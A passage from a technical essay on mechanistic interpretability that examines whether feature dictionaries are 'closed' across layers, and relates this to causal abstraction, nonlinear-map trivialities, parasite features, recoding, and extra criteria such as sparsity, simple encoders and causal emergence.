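This equation is true of any features and any rule, because $e_\ell$ is whatever the rule gets wrong. Including the error term is a reasonable compromise if the error is small or if only its statistics matter. But finding the error for a new text requires running the original network, so the features predict only as much as $g_\ell$ does. Closure is therefore still relevant when we accept an error term, but it becomes a matter of degree.

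### What a rule may leave out

The claim that rules exist only if the features are closed is true almost by definition. Sun proves a similar condition for changes to a network's input, such as rotating the hue of an object in a picture. An operation on the features can reproduce such a change if and only if states that the encoder maps to the same features still map to the same features after the change.

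For linear encoders and linear changes, this shows which omissions do harm. Let $r$ be the part of the state that the encoder keeps and $k$ the part that it discards, and suppose that

$$r' = A r + C k, \qquad k' = D r + B k.$$

Only $C$ can prevent a rule for $r$, because it is the only term that brings discarded information back into the features. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the contribution $Ck$ divided by the size of $Ar$. If the two contributions are uncorrelated, the best rule has a relative error of

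$$\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{1+\kappa^2}},$$

which is about 0.10 for $\kappa = 0.1$ and 0.71 for $\kappa = 1$. Sun derives a formula of this form and, on trained weights, compares $\kappa$ with the number of dimensions the encoder effectively keeps. The correlation with how well a rule worked was −0.968 for $\kappa$ and 0.502 for the number of dimensions. Real vision networks don't meet the conditions that make the formula exact, but the comparison supports the idea that what a description leaves out matters more than how much.

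However, a rule can exist without being useful. When reconstruction is perfect, one possible rule is to decode the features and run the layer itself on the result. This rule is exact, but in GPT-2 small it contains the layer's roughly 7 million weights as well as two dictionaries, so it is no easier to understand than the layer. This objection doesn't refute the premise, which is only that explanation requires closure, not that closure is enough. But some other requirement then has to ensure that the rule is simple.

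### Causal abstraction and edited activations

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. It compares the two under interventions, which set some variable to a chosen value and let everything after it run as usual. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every permitted intervention $i$,

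$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

The commuting condition requires that intervening on the network, running it and translating the result give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. The closure equation has the same form, but it covers one layer instead of the whole run and involves no intervention. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the goal of sparse autoencoders as finding a causal abstraction of the network.

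Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the condition with a small network for the matching task. The algorithm has variables $B_1$ for "the first pair match" and $B_2$ for "the second pair match", and an output $C$ that is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$. In the network, two neurons compute the positive parts of $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and two more do the same for $x_3$ and $x_4$. The map $\tau$ sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two neurons are equal. If the first pair differ and the second pair match, the output is 0. Copying in the first two neurons' values from an input whose first pair match sets both neurons to zero and changes the network's output to 1. Setting $B_1$ to 1 in the algorithm also changes its output to 1.

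Closure on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that features will pass such a test. Suppose two coordinates of the activation, $a$ and $c$, are equal on every ordinary text, and the layer computes $a' = c$ and $c' = c$. On ordinary text, $a$ follows the rule $a' = a$ exactly. But if a researcher changes $a$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $c$ at 0, the next value of $a$ is 0, while the rule predicts 1. The rule is accurate on ordinary text even though it misdescribes how the layer computes $a'$. Testing closure on edited activations too would reveal the mistake.

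### What an unrestricted encoder can fit

Interventions are a demanding test only if the translation between network and algorithm is limited. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\tau$ may begin with any invertible function of each layer's activations, every algorithm is an abstraction of every network, provided that:

- there are countably many possible inputs, as there are for text;
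- each layer gives different activations for different inputs;
- at each layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem permits only interventions that use values produced by real inputs. Under its assumptions, an activation identifies the input, so a complicated enough function can calculate any of the algorithm's variables from the activation, whether or not the network calculates them. Since each output has some activation that leads to it, the function's inverse can turn an edited variable into an activation with the desired effect.

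Similar reasoning shows that closure is trivial if the encoders are unrestricted. For example, an algorithm can put the words of a text in alphabetical order by repeatedly swapping the first neighbouring pair that is out of order. We can define the features at layer $\ell$ as the word order after $\ell$ swaps. An encoder powerful enough to recover the text from the activation can compute these features. Each layer's features then exactly determine the next layer's, even though the network doesn't sort the words.

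Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such translations can be learned. They used indirect-object identification, with an algorithm whose inner variable records whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Their score is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's when the inner variable's value is taken from another prompt. For Pythia-410M, a nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. The model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps scored close to 100 per cent only with the fully trained model.

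The nonlinear maps failed, though, on test prompts with names absent from the maps' training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalisation is the right response to the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived translation, but not that this explains its behaviour, since such a translation is unlikely to help predict what the network does with new inputs. For closure, this suggests fitting the encoders and rules on some texts and testing them on texts about different people and subjects. But a hand-written version of the sorting encoder would work on every text, so this test can't replace limits on the encoder.

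Limiting the translation to linear maps isn't enough either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model that uses a direction for grammatical number to choose correctly between "is" and "are". They add a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones and has no outgoing connections. They then treat the direction halfway between the number direction and the gender neuron's direction as a feature. Copying this feature's value from a text about a woman into a text about a man also moves the activation along the number direction, which can change the verb from "is" to "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. A standard search for linear translations also found features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

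A closure test on ordinary text can detect such a feature. Suppose the number direction is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, the gender direction is +1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones, and the feature is their sum. "The men" and "the woman" then both have the value 0, but one takes "are" and the other "is", so the feature doesn't determine whether a plural verb comes next. The copied coordinate $a$ had the opposite fault, since it was closed on ordinary text but failed when edited. Researchers should therefore run both tests before relying on a feature.

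### Closed features are easy to find

The claim that few useful sets of features are closed would be false without the word "useful". We can divide a network's possible outputs into groups in any way, and define the feature at every layer as the group that the final output will belong to. This feature has the same value at every layer, so it is closed. Ten possible outputs can be grouped in 115,975 ways, each of which gives a closed feature.

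Such features amount to computing the final output early, and they are trivial because the encoder performs the computation that needed explaining. Two other trivial cases are constant features, which contain no information, and the full state, which leaves the layer as it was. These two are the ends of the lattice of closed descriptions, with many others in between. The premise is more plausible for features that people actually extract. None of the sets of 32 functions that Dhor and Chen measured was exactly invariant, and exact lumpability is rare among Markov chains too. But if no realistic dictionary is exactly closed, closure can only rank dictionaries by how far they fall short, not sort them into good and bad. The ranking also depends on how one weights the features, as the effect of whitening showed.

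### Recoding

Any invertible recoding of closed features is also closed. If $z_{\ell+1} = g_\ell(z_\ell)$, and $T_\ell$ is an invertible function for each layer, the recoded features $\tilde z_\ell = T_\ell(z_\ell)$ follow the rule

$$\tilde z_{\ell+1} = T_{\ell+1}\Big(g_\ell\big(T_\ell^{-1}(\tilde z_\ell)\big)\Big).$$

If a set of features has closed dynamics, so does any invertible recoding of it, because one can update the recoded features by undoing the recoding, applying the old rule and recoding the result. Closure can therefore favour one level of description (which differences between states the features record), but not one way of expressing those differences.

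In the matching task, more than one pair of variables is closed. Instead of $B_1$ and $B_2$, one could use $D_1$, which indicates whether the first pair match, and $D_2$, which is already the final answer. Each pair of variables can be calculated from the other, since $B_2$ is 1 exactly when $D_1 = D_2$. With $B_1$ and $B_2$, the last step compares two judgements, while with $D_1$ and $D_2$ it just copies $D_2$. These sound like different explanations, and closure gives no reason to choose between them.

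Dhor and Chen prove a linear version of this limit. If one uses the same recoding $T$ at both layers, the matrix $A$ of an invariant set of functions becomes $TAT^{-1}$. This preserves its eigenvalues and the number and sizes of the blocks in its Jordan form, the simplest form that a change of coordinates can give it. If every layer has its own dictionary, fewer properties are preserved. The matrix then becomes $T_{\ell+1} A\, T_\ell^{-1}$, and if $A$ is invertible, choosing $T_{\ell+1} = T_\ell A^{-1}$ turns it into the identity matrix. The layer then appears to do nothing, because its computation is now part of the change of dictionary.

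Causal abstraction has the same problem. Invertible translations preserve the commuting condition, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match doesn't show where each of the algorithm's variables is in the network. To locate the variables, researchers usually require each one to have a separate set of neurons or directions.

The level of description may be enough for some purposes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare models without naming any features. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. They then measured whether activations alone could distinguish the transformers for one algorithm from those for another, ignoring differences that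 a linear map could remove. The score is close to 1 when the activations can't distinguish them. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A comparison that ignores linear recodings can therefore distinguish broad kinds of algorithm, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know what a particular feature means.

### Which extra requirements help?

Since closure permits both trivial features and arbitrary recodings, it needs other requirements. The most important is that encoders be simple. A single linear map followed by a threshold usually can't compute what the remaining layers compute, so it can't produce the final output from an early layer. It may be able to near the end of the network, but by that point the network has computed the answer. Requiring simple encoders also excludes the sorting example and most nonlinear recodings, but not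 constant features or the full state, which have the simplest encoders of all.

Sparsity excludes the full state in its usual coordinates, because nearly every number in the residual stream is nonzero. It also excludes most mixtures of sparse features, because mixing makes more features active at once. But a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation is both sparse and closed. Constant features can be sparse too, as the collapse under a strong closure penalty showed.

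Requiring short rules, in which each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, excludes the lookup table and rules that contain the whole layer. But this requirement alone favours features that never change, such as $D_1$ and $D_2$ in the matching task, because copying is the shortest rule. To avoid this, the criterion must also count the encoder's length. $D_2$ needs an encoder that tests both pairs and compares the results, whereas $B_1$ and $B_2$ need only one test each. How to weigh an encoder's complexity against its accuracy is an old question about probes, the small models trained to read information from activations. Sutter and colleagues review several proposals and conclude that nobody has settled it.

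Requiring features to be relevant to the output excludes constant features, because replacing activations with a constant ruins the model's predictions. The full state and the final output both easily meet this requirement.

The remaining proposal comes from causal emergence, which looks for the levels of description at which causes and effects are most closely tied. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, argues that lumpability and causal closure show only that a description is valid, not that it contributes anything. To measure the contribution, Hoel treats all $n$ states at a level as equally likely and calculates two quantities. Determinism is $1 - H(Z' \mid Z)/\log_2 n$, where $Z'$ is the next state, and it is 1 if every state has a certain successor. Specificity is $H(Z')/\log_2 n$, which is 1 if the successors are spread evenly over all the states. The score of a level is

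$$\text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

and multiplying it by $\log_2 n$ gives the effective information, which an earlier version of the theory used.

Suppose eight states are split into two blocks of four, and each state moves to a random member of its own block. The uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits out of a possible 3, so determinism is $\tfrac{1}{3}$, specificity is 1 and the score is $\tfrac{1}{3}$. If each block is treated as a single state, it always leads to itself, so grouping raises the score by $\tfrac{2}{3}$, to 1, but effective information is 1 bit at both levels. If each of the eight states instead always leads to itself, the blocks are as closed as before, but the detailed description already scores 1, so grouping doesn't raise the score.

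A transformer's layers resemble the second system more than the first. They are deterministic. If they also map different inputs to different outputs, as the theorem about unrestricted maps assumes, the full state already has the highest possible score, so no set of features can improve on it. Hoel acknowledges that causal emergence disappears under such conditions.

Effective information has other drawbacks as a way to choose features. In a transformer, $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the closure gap, except that Hoel weights all codes equally instead of by how often they occur in text. Determinism therefore adds little to a closure test. Specificity excludes constant features, but it is highest for features whose values stay the same from $Z$ to $Z'$. Because of the factor $\log_2 n$, effective information also tends to be highest for the most detailed description.

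The table shows which unwanted cases each requirement excludes:

| Requirement | Constant features | Full state | Output computed early | Recoded features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple encoders | no | no | yes, except in late layers | nonlinear ones |
| Sparsity | no | yes | no | most mixtures |
| Short rules | no | yes | no | some |
| Relevance to the output | yes | no | no | no |
| Effective information | yes | no | no | no |

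Requiring simple encoders, short rules and relevance to the output rules out the three trivial cases, and sparsity removes many of the recodings. Permutations and changes of scale remain, but they don't affect what a feature means. A more serious gap is that sparsity doesn't determine whether to use, for example, separate features for "blue" and "square" or a single feature for "blue square".

Closure is still needed alongside the other requirements because none of them checks whether the features omit something that the next layer uses. In the film-review example, the favourability of the words has a simple encoder and can matter to the output, but only a closure test reveals that the features leave out the effect of the word "not". The argument lacks evidence that this matters in practice. Kaneko and colleagues' features, which were trained to predict the next layer's code, were good at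 steering text, but nobody has yet shown that choosing the more closed of two otherwise similar dictionaries leads to better explanations of a language model.
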